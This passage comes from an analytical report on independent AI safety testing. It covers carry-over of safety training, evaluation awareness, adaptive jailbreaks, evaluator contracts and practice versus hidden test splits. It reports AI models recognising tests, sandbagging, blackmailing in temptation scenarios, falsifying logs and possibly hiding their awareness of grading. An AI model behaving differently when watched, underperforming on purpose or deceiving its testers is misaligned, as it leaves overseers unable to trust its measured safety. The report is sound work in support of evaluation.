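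### Which kinds of variety seem to matter

When Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one benchmark, the repairs no longer carried over to other benchmarks. One team, given a single prompt-injection benchmark, closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 11.9% on the other.

They repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark, and every team improved on its own benchmark. The researchers then tested each team's winner on three other benchmarks, and the average change was close to zero for all three teams.

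The main experiments combined several benchmarks so that narrow repairs would score poorly. The agents' score was the geometric mean of their improvements on each benchmark, which is zero if any one improvement is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas a simple average would give it 53%. The jailbreak benchmarks also used three quite different styles of attack, so a method that recognised only one style could not score well.

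Anthropic's experiments suggest the same thing. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied background instructions to some ordinary safety training, without changing the users' requests. The model then improved slightly but noticeably faster on the three temptation tests. They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

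The amount of data seems to matter less than its variety and quality. Anthropic's 3 million tokens of advice did as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and Chen and colleagues found that larger training sets did not produce better scores. In the final step of preparing Anthropic's advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely. When Anthropic skipped that step, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

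The advice data differed from the test-like scenarios in several ways at once, so it's hard to say exactly which difference made it work. The user faced the dilemma instead of the model, the model only talked and took no actions, and the answers had been through an extra rewrite. Anthropic's explanation is that the data taught ethical reasoning, which is plausible because including reasons also helped a lot in the test-like scenarios. OpenAI also taught its models principles to reason from, but it did not report a comparison with examples alone, so we can't tell from its result how much the principles contributed.

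The choice of training method can matter more than any of this. On sycophancy, agents that could change the training objective closed 26.4% of the gap, while agents restricted to ordinary training on example answers closed at most 6%, whatever data they used. This result covers one failure in one small model, with a single run per condition.

These results partly answer the developers' complaint that they can't learn enough from a few transcripts. Thirty failures of one kind may teach a model less than a few failures of several kinds with a good explanation of what went wrong. The results also weaken the case for handing over the full test, since the developer can write its own varied examples. Carry-over hardly matters when a fault is narrow enough. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on a specific jailbreak if the aim is to stop that jailbreak.

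### How a model could learn to recognise a test

Safety scenarios often share features, such as a fictional company, news that the model is about to be replaced, and a conveniently timed email containing damaging information. If a developer rewards a model for behaving well in thousands of these scenarios, the model could learn never to blackmail anyone, or it could learn to behave well when it sees these features, since both earn the same reward in training.

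Anthropic researchers working on a related training method suggest that examples of good behaviour can fail because they don't determine which general lesson the model should draw. More varied examples help by making a narrow lesson less reliable. If some dilemmas come from users and others from ordinary office work, a model can't earn the reward just by spotting a suspicious email.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort a score. A model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. At first it recognises half of the scenarios in a test, so its measured misbehaviour rate is 10%. After training on similar scenarios, it recognises 95% of the test scenarios and its measured rate falls to 1%, although it still misbehaves 20% of the time with real users.

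A model could also recognise a test of dangerous skills and do worse on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Its low score would make it look safe.

### Evidence that models recognise tests

In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recalled that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the first model his team saw raise, unprompted, the possibility that it was being tested. It did so in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. By the release of Sonnet 4.5, remarks such as "I think you're testing me" appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but said its test scenarios urgently needed to be more realistic. Its Mythos model more often mentioned being tested than earlier Claude models did, according to The Information.

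Other companies' models do this too. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the safety lab Neo Research found signs of it in several Chinese models, and that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the lab's measure. These percentages can't be compared to show a trend because the testers used different scenarios and definitions.

Apollo's finding about GPT-5.5, mentioned earlier, is more informative because it includes a comparison. The model showed signs of awareness in 52% of the samples in which a high score threatened its release, and in none of the comparison samples. Yet it scored at least 99.6% on all the sandbagging tasks that OpenAI lists. The scenario was evidently recognisable, but there is little sign that it lowered the model's scores. It is unclear whether GPT-5.5 would have been as honest if the threat had looked real.

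A model's reasoning can also mention tests less often without the model becoming less aware of them. According to Forkast, Apollo made this point about GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast went further and concluded that the model had learned to hide its awareness, because it reasons about how it will be graded more often than its predecessor does at similar levels of effort. That makes it unlikely that GPT-5.6 Sol had stopped thinking about tests, but it doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. METR has a similar worry about behaviour. It might become more concerned if future models show far fewer bad tendencies, because those models may have learned to evade detection.

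OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) treats models' awareness of being tested as a limitation of its fixed tests. The company combines those tests with monitoring during training and deployment and with adversarial audits. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of press reporting, adds that inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

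### Whether access to tests causes awareness

The findings about Sonnet 4.5, Mythos and GPT-5.5 show that models recognise tests, but not how they learned to. Apollo tested the same GPT-5.5 model in both conditions, so the gap between 52% and 0% comes from the scenario and doesn't indicate whether OpenAI had seen Apollo's tests.

OpenAI's study with Apollo provides the best evidence that training on safety scenarios can make a model more aware that it is being tested. This awareness rose after anti-scheming training, but OpenAI found that it also rose during ordinary training for capability.

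Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied a stage of o3's training in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. At that stage, OpenAI was rewarding the model for solving problems and had not yet begun its safety training. The share of safety-test samples in which the model mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the stage, although the training included no alignment scenarios. Access to safety tests therefore can't be the only reason a model mentions being tested. A model rewarded for passing checks has a reason to think about who is checking and how, whatever the subject.

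Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked a wider behavior they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario. They compared the model at the end of capability training with the o3 that OpenAI released, and found that the later safety training had no consistent effect on metagaming.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
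|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately doing badly on questions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

On a third test, with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The researchers can't yet say whether o3's strong result on the log test means it learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about grading. Awareness doesn't always improve behaviour, since awareness and deliberately bad answers rose together on the test for such answers. A model can also recognise a test but guess wrongly what the testers want.

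Models may learn about tests even when the developer and evaluator have no arrangement, because evaluators publish papers and sample transcripts, and journalists quote them. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail test, since a later model might have been trained on text about it.

A direct experiment would train one copy of a model on an evaluator's own scenarios and another copy on the same number of independently written scenarios about the same dangers. Researchers would then compare the two copies' behaviour and signs of test awareness on the evaluator's remaining scenarios and on realistic new ones. Anthropic came fairly close when it compared test-like scenarios with advice, but it reported only behaviour, not awareness. For now, it is reasonable to suspect that training on an evaluator's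 scenarios makes them easier for the model to recognise, but not to blame disclosure every time a model says it is being tested.

Developers can watch for the problem during training. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased signs of awareness. This filter is useful, but it only catches awareness that a judge can see. OpenAI warns that training directly against a model's written reasoning may teach the model to avoid detection.

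### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Tests of safeguards have a similar weakness when they use a fixed set of attacks, because a real attacker who fails will try something else. Even a good repair can therefore look much stronger in such a test than it is in practice.

Part of the gap comes from repeated attempts. In the earlier example of 400 attacks, the thorough developer reduced its model's true break rate to 4%. An attacker who tries 50 different attacks drawn at random from the same pool still has an 87% chance that at least one will work. If the true rate were 1%, the chance would be about 39%. An attacker who studies each refusal before choosing the next attack should do better than one who picks at random.

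The jailbreak experiments by Chen and colleagues show that a repair may give little protection against even a modest change in the attacks. Each team's winning method had improved its score on one set of attacks but gave almost no protection, on average, against other sets that were already published. No attacker was adapting to the repaired models.

A fixed test can also reward a model for refusing everything. On one jailbreak benchmark, the methods researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while the methods they accepted closed 28.6%. A developer that tunes its model to a fixed set of attacks may therefore get a lower break rate but a much less useful product.

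OpenAI gives no typical figure for the difference between fixed and adaptive test results. A single figure would mean little because the difference depends on the attacker's skill, time and feedback. It can be very large. AISI's attack on GPT-5.5, for example, worked on every malicious request in the test. OpenAI argues that a test of simple prompts supports only a claim about simple prompts, and that a claim about expert misuse requires testing the strongest credible attack within a stated budget. It adds that an unrealistically large budget can make a weakness look worse than it is.

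Protections outside the model can narrow the gap. If the developer in the example bans an account after five failed attacks, the attacker's chance of success falls from 87% to about 18%, at least until the attacker opens another account. A fixed test that sends each attack separately doesn't measure this protection or the attacker's ability to learn.

An evaluator can measure a model's resistance to adaptive attack by recording how long a skilled team takes to find an attack that works. If AISI needed six hours to find one before a repair and found none in sixty hours afterwards, that would be good evidence of a real improvement. It would be hard for a developer to tune a model to this measure by blocking old attacks, because the team would be inventing new ones.

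## What current agreements let developers see

How much a developer can tune its model to an outside test depends partly on its agreement with the evaluator. Most of the terms that companies have published protect the developer's secrets from the evaluator. They cover what the evaluator may reveal, who must approve its report and what the developer may cut. Very few cover what the developer may do with the test. The clearest rule on that comes from a European code of practice.

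### Six questions for any agreement

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who owns the test items and the transcripts? | The owner can reuse them, and can often stop others from doing so |
| May the developer train on them? | If it does, a later score on the same items means little |
| How many runs may the developer have, and on how many candidates? | More runs leave more room for luck in the best score |
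| Who sees the results first? | The developer may be able to change the model before anyone else knows |
| Who approves publication? | Bad results may never reach the public |
| Who pays? | An evaluator may not be able to afford to annoy the developer |

Owning a test is separate from having permission to train on it. A developer can own a test and promise not to train on it, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. A developer may also have many transcripts from a test it doesn't own, and nobody has told it not to use them.

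A clause meant to protect the test has to explicitly ban other uses besides training, such as choosing between candidate models, adjusting a filter or writing imitations of the test to train on.

Published agreements leave some of these questions open. The missing rule may be in an unpublished part of the contract or in a separate confidentiality agreement, or the two sides may never have discussed it. So if a published agreement doesn't mention training on the test items, the developer may or may not be allowed to do it.

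### OpenAI's contract excerpts

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts, which it called illustrative, from its agreements with outside organisations that test its models before release. The excerpts are clearest about publication. An evaluator may use its work for research and publish it non-commercially, but it must not reveal OpenAI's confidential information and must get OpenAI's written approval first. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It therefore sees every such report before the public does and can refuse to approve it.

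OpenAI names three reports that came out after such a review: METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1, and one on GPT-5 by the security company Irregular. Evaluators can evidently publish under these terms. But readers can't see any report that OpenAI turned down, or any sentence that an evaluator softened to get approval, so they can't tell from these three reports how often either happens.

The definition of confidential information includes OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released that particular version or snapshot by the date the evaluator wants to publish.

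Suppose an evaluator runs the same 400 attacks on five successive snapshots of a model, and 48, 44, 41, 37 and 30 of them succeed. Once OpenAI releases the fifth snapshot, the evaluator can ask for approval to report its break rate of 7.5%. The other four snapshots are still non-public and will probably remain so, which keeps their results confidential unless OpenAI agrees otherwise. A reader who sees only the 7.5% can't tell whether OpenAI steadily fixed the model or whether the rate is low partly because OpenAI released the snapshot that happened to score best. The example is realistic, since OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that assessors of o3 received both early checkpoints and final candidates.

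OpenAI has a fair reason to keep the scores of abandoned prototypes private, because a bad score for an unfinished model could mislead people about the finished one. It has much less reason to hide how many versions the evaluator tested, since letting the evaluator publish that number would do OpenAI almost no harm.

The excerpts are less clear about ownership. The evaluator either "retains" the right to use its work product or gets that right back from OpenAI under a licence, "as applicable". A licence back makes sense only if OpenAI owns the work, so OpenAI apparently owns it under some agreements. The excerpts don't define work product, which might mean only the report and the transcripts, or might also include attacks that the evaluator wrote for the job.

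Another excerpt treats all of the evaluator's work product as OpenAI's confidential information, which the evaluator may use only to perform services for OpenAI. Read literally and on its own, this would stop an evaluator from testing a Google model with attacks it wrote for OpenAI. The right to do non-commercial research loosens this restriction, as does an exception for information the evaluator already rightfully had. An evaluator that brings its own attacks is therefore better off than one that writes them under the contract. A company that sells tests to several developers would be wise to get an explicit exemption.

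A third excerpt refers to a "researcher" instead of a supplier, and probably comes from a different kind of agreement. Its terms are looser. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and the researcher may publish findings about the generally available version of a model without OpenAI's written approval. An evaluator with these terms could repeat its test on the released model and publish the results. This is a useful safeguard, but retesting can't recover the results from earlier snapshots.

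The excerpts contain no limit on how many candidates OpenAI may submit or how often, and no rule on whether it may train on test items, transcripts or scores. OpenAI's offer to retain no data "where needed" is a technical protection for some tests. It doesn't settle what OpenAI may do with material that an evaluator deliberately shares.

These gaps are harder for outsiders to fill because the agreement makes its own terms confidential. An evaluator that had negotiated a strict ban on training could not tell its readers about it without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI would presumably be glad to give permission, and a result that comes with such a statement deserves more trust than one without.

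OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in cash, free use of its models, or both, though some decline. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the result. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still want to be invited back. Declining payment doesn't entirely solve that problem, since unpaid evaluators need early access to the next model as much as paid ones do.

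### Time to fix findings before publication

OpenAI's principles of September 2026 go further in describing what outside assessors should examine. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts, wrote them, and Constantin summarised them for The Next Web. OpenAI wants assessors to review its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of a given activity. A safety case must state its assumptions and the remaining risk. OpenAI also wants assessors to attack its safeguards with grey-box access and test how agents behave around access controls and sandboxes.

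Part of OpenAI's proposal could help protect outside tests. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether its teams followed the conditions of a safety case, and whether its training methods reward deception or getting around restrictions. If a safety case relies on an evaluator's break rate, one condition could be that nobody had trained the model on the evaluator's attacks. An assessor with access to the training records could check this, which would be better evidence than the developer's word. This would extend OpenAI's proposal, and OpenAI has not promised it.

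The principles also give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. Software security researchers similarly tend to tell a company about a flaw privately and publish after an agreed period, normally 90 days for Google's Project Zero. This arrangement is sensible for a specific flaw, since publishing early would help attackers.

It works less well for a score. If the thorough developer in the 400-attack example repairs its model before the report comes out, the evaluator could publish the original 10%, the zero from rerunning the old attacks, or the roughly 4% from new ones. The developer will prefer the zero, which would be accurate only for the original 400 attacks.

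Readers need to see both the 10% and the 4%, with their dates. The two sides should agree on this before the test, because afterwards the developer knows which figure makes it look better. They should also agree on when the delay will end, since a delay with no limit works much like a veto. If the developer releases the model during the repair period, customers will be using a product with a fault that only the developer and the evaluator know about. If the fault is serious, the developer ought to delay the launch to allow time to fix it.

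### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic has given up more control over publication than OpenAI did in its 2025 contracts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic had recently signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

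METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture, according to a Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

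This reverses the default in OpenAI's excerpts, where the evaluator may not publish until the developer approves. Here, the evaluator may publish everything except passages that fall into a listed category. The right to complain publicly about a redaction is also useful because it gives the developer a reason not to cut too much.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a far wider power than the October categories allowed. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It could also share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

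Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is believable given the subject. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who can't see it can't judge whether METR chose the right one. The assessment may have run under a different agreement from the one announced in October, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic broke or stretched the newer terms.

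The difference between the two sets of terms could determine whether the public learns how a developer got its score on a safety test. The number of candidates tested and the number of runs are normally non-public, so a developer with the wider power could cut them. Under the narrower terms, METR could probably publish both, because neither looks much like customer data, legal advice or model architecture.

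In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The November assessment partly supports this doubt, since outsiders had to take METR's reading of the evidence largely on trust. But it is somewhat reassuring that METR could tell them so, because a developer that wanted a compliant evaluator would not normally let it disclose that most of the best evidence was missing.

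The reported terms cover what METR may see and publish, but Сизов's account includes no rule on what Anthropic may do with METR's tests. This is less of a problem than it would be for an evaluator with a fixed set of attacks, because much of METR's work at Anthropic is reading documents, using internal tools and talking to staff. Still, the embedded team works in Anthropic's offices and on its laptops, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. If METR writes hidden test items there, it has to keep them from Anthropic employees working nearby while using computers that Anthropic controls.

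Brundage and colleagues complained in January 2026 that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors' extensive use of non-public information. Anthropic's arrangement partly addresses this complaint. But assessors also find it harder to keep secrets from Anthropic under this arrangement, which is a reason to keep any hidden test set with staff who are not embedded there.

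Anthropic accepts that evaluators should be independent and says they shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The embedded team does depend on Anthropic operationally in a small way, since it could do little of this work if Anthropic took the laptops back. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. However, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while a bank can't remove its examiners.

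Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Keeping a test secret makes it harder to repeat, since anyone can download a public one. But a second evaluator could repeat a secret test under a confidentiality agreement, without the developer seeing it.

### Gray Swan's two businesses

Gray Swan is a security company that publishes safety rankings of AI models and also sells services to the companies that build them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks and 78 model releases. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks and keep the test items private so that the items stay out of training data. They run new releases on the benchmarks and publish every result. For example, on the test of safeguards against chemical weapons requests, GPT-6.2 Astra has a break rate of 1.4% and Google's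 Gemini 4 Neon has a break rate of 5.7%.

These are good terms for public results. Developers don't get to approve results, and they can't have a poor score on a released model quietly dropped.

The private side offers developers much more. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises scores for comparing a developer's checkpoints, safeguard configurations and rivals' models. Customers can buy reproducible transcripts, severity judgments and the raw data from each attempt. Gray Swan suggests using the continuous stream of findings in "guardrail design, RLHF, and post-training safety work" (RLHF is a common method of training models on human preferences). It also sells safety training for models whose developers release the weights.

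This package falls near the bottom of the earlier table of disclosure levels, with transcripts and repeated runs. That is fine for a practice set, because Gray Swan's customers are buying a way to find faults and should get as much detail as they can use.

The practice material and the attacks used in the ranking may be closely related. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models for prizes, and the tracker's attacks come partly from these. The automated attacker that Gray Swan runs for its customers also learned from the competitions. A customer could therefore train its model on the automated attacker's transcripts and then be ranked partly on attacks from the same competitions, without ever seeing a private benchmark item. If the two sets of attacks share templates or styles, the model's break rate will fall more in the ranking than it would against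 new kinds of attack.

A customer's better score could also come entirely from real improvements in safety. A developer that pays for thousands of attacks and fixes the weaknesses they reveal should end up with a safer model than one that doesn't. To tell the two explanations apart, Gray Swan could compare customers with other developers on its benchmarks and then on attacks from a new competition. If the customers' lead was much smaller on the new attacks, some of that lead probably came from practice on similar material.

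The competitions are a promising source for that check. In the one that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and succeeded 2.8% of the time. Only 1,179 of them broke any model. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. People competing for money will drop an attack that has stopped working, so a developer gains little by blocking last quarter's attacks.

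A separate worry is that a firm that ranks its own customers has a commercial reason to score them generously, as credit-rating agencies do when bond issuers pay for the ratings. Gray Swan also appears to be grading a system that it helped to make, which is a more direct conflict. The tracker's list of changes for 2 December 2026 includes new results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", and Cygnet is a Gray Swan product. The model without that label came last in November's competition, so a good score for the Cygnet version would also advertise Gray Swan's product.

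None of this shows that Gray Swan has favoured anyone. OpenAI's models did well and Nvidia's did badly, but that could reflect only their safeguards. Gray Swan has an independence policy for the tracker, which would settle the points above only if it identifies the paying customers, separates the staff who write the private items from those who advise developers, and forbids the sale of attacks that share templates with the benchmarks.

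### Government testers

Government institutes have an advantage over commercial evaluators because taxpayers fund them and they don't need developers' business, but they still need access to developers' models. The British institute, AISI, has kept parts of its methods from companies since 2024 so that companies can't manipulate its tests, but it has no legal power to demand access to their models.

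In September 2026 Anthropic refused AISI a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.1, although the institute had tested earlier Anthropic models with deep access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the refusal worried people at AISI and elsewhere in the British government. An evaluator in AISI's position can set any secrecy terms it likes for its test, but a developer that dislikes them can decline the test. That probably makes AISI more willing to share results than it would be if the law guaranteed it pre-release access.

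The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. According to the announcement, the institute and its British counterpart planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The announcement did not cover what the companies might do with the test items. The US government has not disclosed its testing framework of August 2026, so outsiders can't use it to find out whether companies receive transcripts, how often they may resubmit a model or who sees the results first.

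Governments have good reasons to keep their tests of AI models' weapons skills secret, and some of the questions may be dangerous in themselves. Those reasons don't apply to the terms of access. A government could state, without revealing any questions, that a company may submit two candidate models and will get total scores but no transcripts.

The order in which governments test also matters. The United States has reportedly asked to test models before the UK does. If the American testers share detailed findings and the developer acts on them, the British testers will receive a model already adjusted in response to the American tests. That does no harm if the British testers use different attacks. But the two institutes have worked closely together, and if they share a set of attacks, the second institute's score will be less independent than it looks. They could avoid this by splitting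 the shared set before testing starts.

### How much testing fits into the time

Contracts and principles matter less if the evaluator runs out of time. Recent pre-release tests have typically lasted a few days to a few weeks, and even AISI's lightest round takes one or two weeks. Embedded teams get more time, but their work covers more than testing one model.

Evaluators can do less testing than their number of days with a model suggests. Axios reports that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers. The developer limits how fast they can use it, so they quickly reach the cap and can't finish large tests before release. Larger tests are also becoming too expensive for some researchers because they use so much computing power.

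AISI's cyber tests show how quickly a token cap could limit testing. AISI ran GPT-5.5 ten times on a simulated corporate network, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens per attempt, or a billion in total. If a shared connection allowed an evaluator ten million tokens an hour (an invented figure), using that full budget would take 100 hours, or just over four days of continuous running. A week would then be too short to test a second network in the same way or to run a retest.

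A speed limit therefore also limits the number of runs, even when the agreement doesn't mention them. It protects the test poorly, because it restricts the evaluator's measurements but not the developer's use of what it has already seen. An agreement should state the speed and computing budget as well as the dates, and reserve some of both for the retest. Otherwise the evaluator will use its whole allowance to find faults and have none left to check the repairs.

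### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require outside testing. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law has no rule on what a developer may do with an outside evaluator's test items.

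The reporting duty is still useful. "Extent" could reasonably include how many versions the evaluator tested and whether it retested the final one, although a lenient reader might accept only a list of names.

The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate the riskiest models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to doing their own tests. They can skip the external evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they looked for evaluators early and found none, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days.

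The code also requires signatories to give a number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce serious risks, and they must not train their models on the test inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission. They normally cannot delay or block publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it.

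These provisions answer several of the six questions in a few lines, but the ban on training leaves other uses open. A developer could read the 40 successful attacks and write a filter rule for each, since that reduces a risk and trains nothing. It could also use the results to choose between candidate models. Whether retraining a separate monitor model would count as training is arguable.

The ban's larger weakness is that it doesn't expressly cover outside tests before release, when a developer has the most to gain from a better score. It appears in the part of the code about monitoring models already on the market, and it refers to test runs made under the access given for that monitoring. For evaluations in general, the code mentions keeping test data out of training only as an example of sound practice. An evaluator that wants the same protection before release could copy the stronger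 wording into its own contract and add filters, imitations and the choice of candidates to the list of uses that need permission.

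## How to divide a test into practice and hidden parts

A contract can forbid a developer from training on a test, but the evaluator can rarely tell whether the developer complied. If the evaluator divides the test into a practice set and a hidden set, it can rely less on the developer's word, because it can measure how much of the improvement on the practice set carries over to the hidden set.

### The procedure

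1. Write more attacks than one round of testing needs, because some will turn out to be faulty and the developer will eventually see others.
2. Sort the attacks into families by the weakness they exploit, such as role-play or splitting a request across several messages.
3. Pick some families at random and hide all their attacks. Hide a few randomly chosen attacks from each of the other families too.
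4. Before the developer sees anything, run the current model on every attack to find out whether the parts are equally hard.
5. Give the developer the remaining attacks as a practice set, with transcripts and scoring rules.
6. Test the repaired model on both parts with the same settings, and tell the developer little about the hidden result.
7. Retire hidden attacks that the developer has seen, and replace them with new ones.

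Sorting attacks into families takes judgement. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles for AI, reviewers treated two puzzles as duplicates if a single program would probably solve both (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). Similarly, the evaluator could put two attacks in the same family if one simple filter rule would stop both, even when one asks for help with malware and the other with fraud.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 attacks, in 100 families of ten. It hides 40 whole families, which is 400 attacks. It also hides 200 attacks from the other 60 families, three or four from each, and releases the remaining 400 for practice. The repaired model might then produce these results:

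| Part of the test | Attacks | Succeeded after the fixes | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice set | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Hidden attacks from families in the practice set | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Hidden families | 400 | 24 | 6% |
| All hidden attacks | 600 | 30 | 5% |

The developer did almost as well on the second row as on the first. It would have done much worse on the second if it had blocked only the exact practice texts, so its fixes seem to work on new attacks of a kind it has practised on. They work less well on unfamiliar kinds. An evaluator that hid only single attacks would have measured 3% and missed most of the problem.

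### What to tell the developer about the hidden part

A developer can tune a model to a hidden test set using only the scores (see the earlier section on repeated testing). To limit this, the evaluator can fix the number of hidden runs in advance, for example at two, and round the scores it reports. With 600 hidden attacks and a 5% break rate, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so rounding to the nearest 2 points mostly removes noise. The evaluator can publish the exact figure after the developer has chosen its final model.

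Disclosing only the hidden attacks that succeeded biases the rest of the hidden set. If the evaluator hands over the 30 that succeeded and keeps the other 570 for next time, every remaining attack is one the model has already stopped. The same model will score close to zero on those, whatever its true break rate. The evaluator could instead describe the weaknesses in words, or choose at random which hidden families to disclose. Otherwise it needs a new hidden set to measure that model again.

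### AILuminate's two halves

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to a hazardous request. It covers 12 categories, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. MLCommons bought prompts from three main suppliers and drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool, with 1,000 per category in each (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). One set is for practice and the other stays confidential. MLCommons also has reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official test and use to check for signs of overfitting.

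Developers can take the test in four forms, which MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes:

| Form | Prompts | What scores the answers | Can the developer publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | An open-source model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | An open-source model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private models | No |
| Official | 12,000, hidden | MLCommons' private models | Yes |

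MLCommons keeps its scoring models secret because a developer could otherwise use a copy to filter out every chatbot answer they would mark as unsafe. The chatbot would then get a perfect score without being completely safe.

The official result is coarse feedback, a grade from "Poor" to "Excellent" overall and for each category. "Good" covers everything from half to one and a half times the violation rate of a reference system, so a developer can't use it to judge small changes. But according to a list of possible safeguards in the paper by Ghosh and colleagues, version 1.0 did not set a very tight limit on how often a developer could be evaluated.

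MLCommons lets developers practise, but it discourages methods that raise the score without a matching gain in safety, such as studying the topics in the hazard categories and training a model to refuse those topics selectively. This rule will be hard to enforce, since the offline practice test exists to help developers align their models to the benchmark. If a developer advertises a result, the product must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the tested version. MLCommons can permanently ban a system from the benchmark if its developer breaks the rules, even by accident.

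The random draw makes the two halves comparable. But MLCommons drew prompts individually and let suppliers write some of them as variants of a common seed, so variants of one seed can land in both halves. The official test is still a good check on whether a developer has memorised the practice prompts, but this overlap makes it a weaker check on whether the model can handle an unfamiliar kind of request. Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that the test leaves out expert attackers who adapt. In a pilot study they describe, an automated attacker raised its prompts' success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement.

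The two MLCommons accounts differ on where the public demo prompts come from. *Technical Users* calls them a sample of the official test, but Ghosh and colleagues say they come from the practice set. Ghosh and colleagues' account is more plausible, because otherwise a tenth of the hidden test would be public.

### ARC Prize's three sets

The non-profit ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks and divides their tasks into public, semi-private and private sets. Anyone can download the public tasks. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, so it has to send those tasks to the companies' computers. It requires the companies to retain no data but accepts that some tasks may leak. Only a few trusted parties can see the private set, which ARC Prize uses to decide the winners of its competitions.

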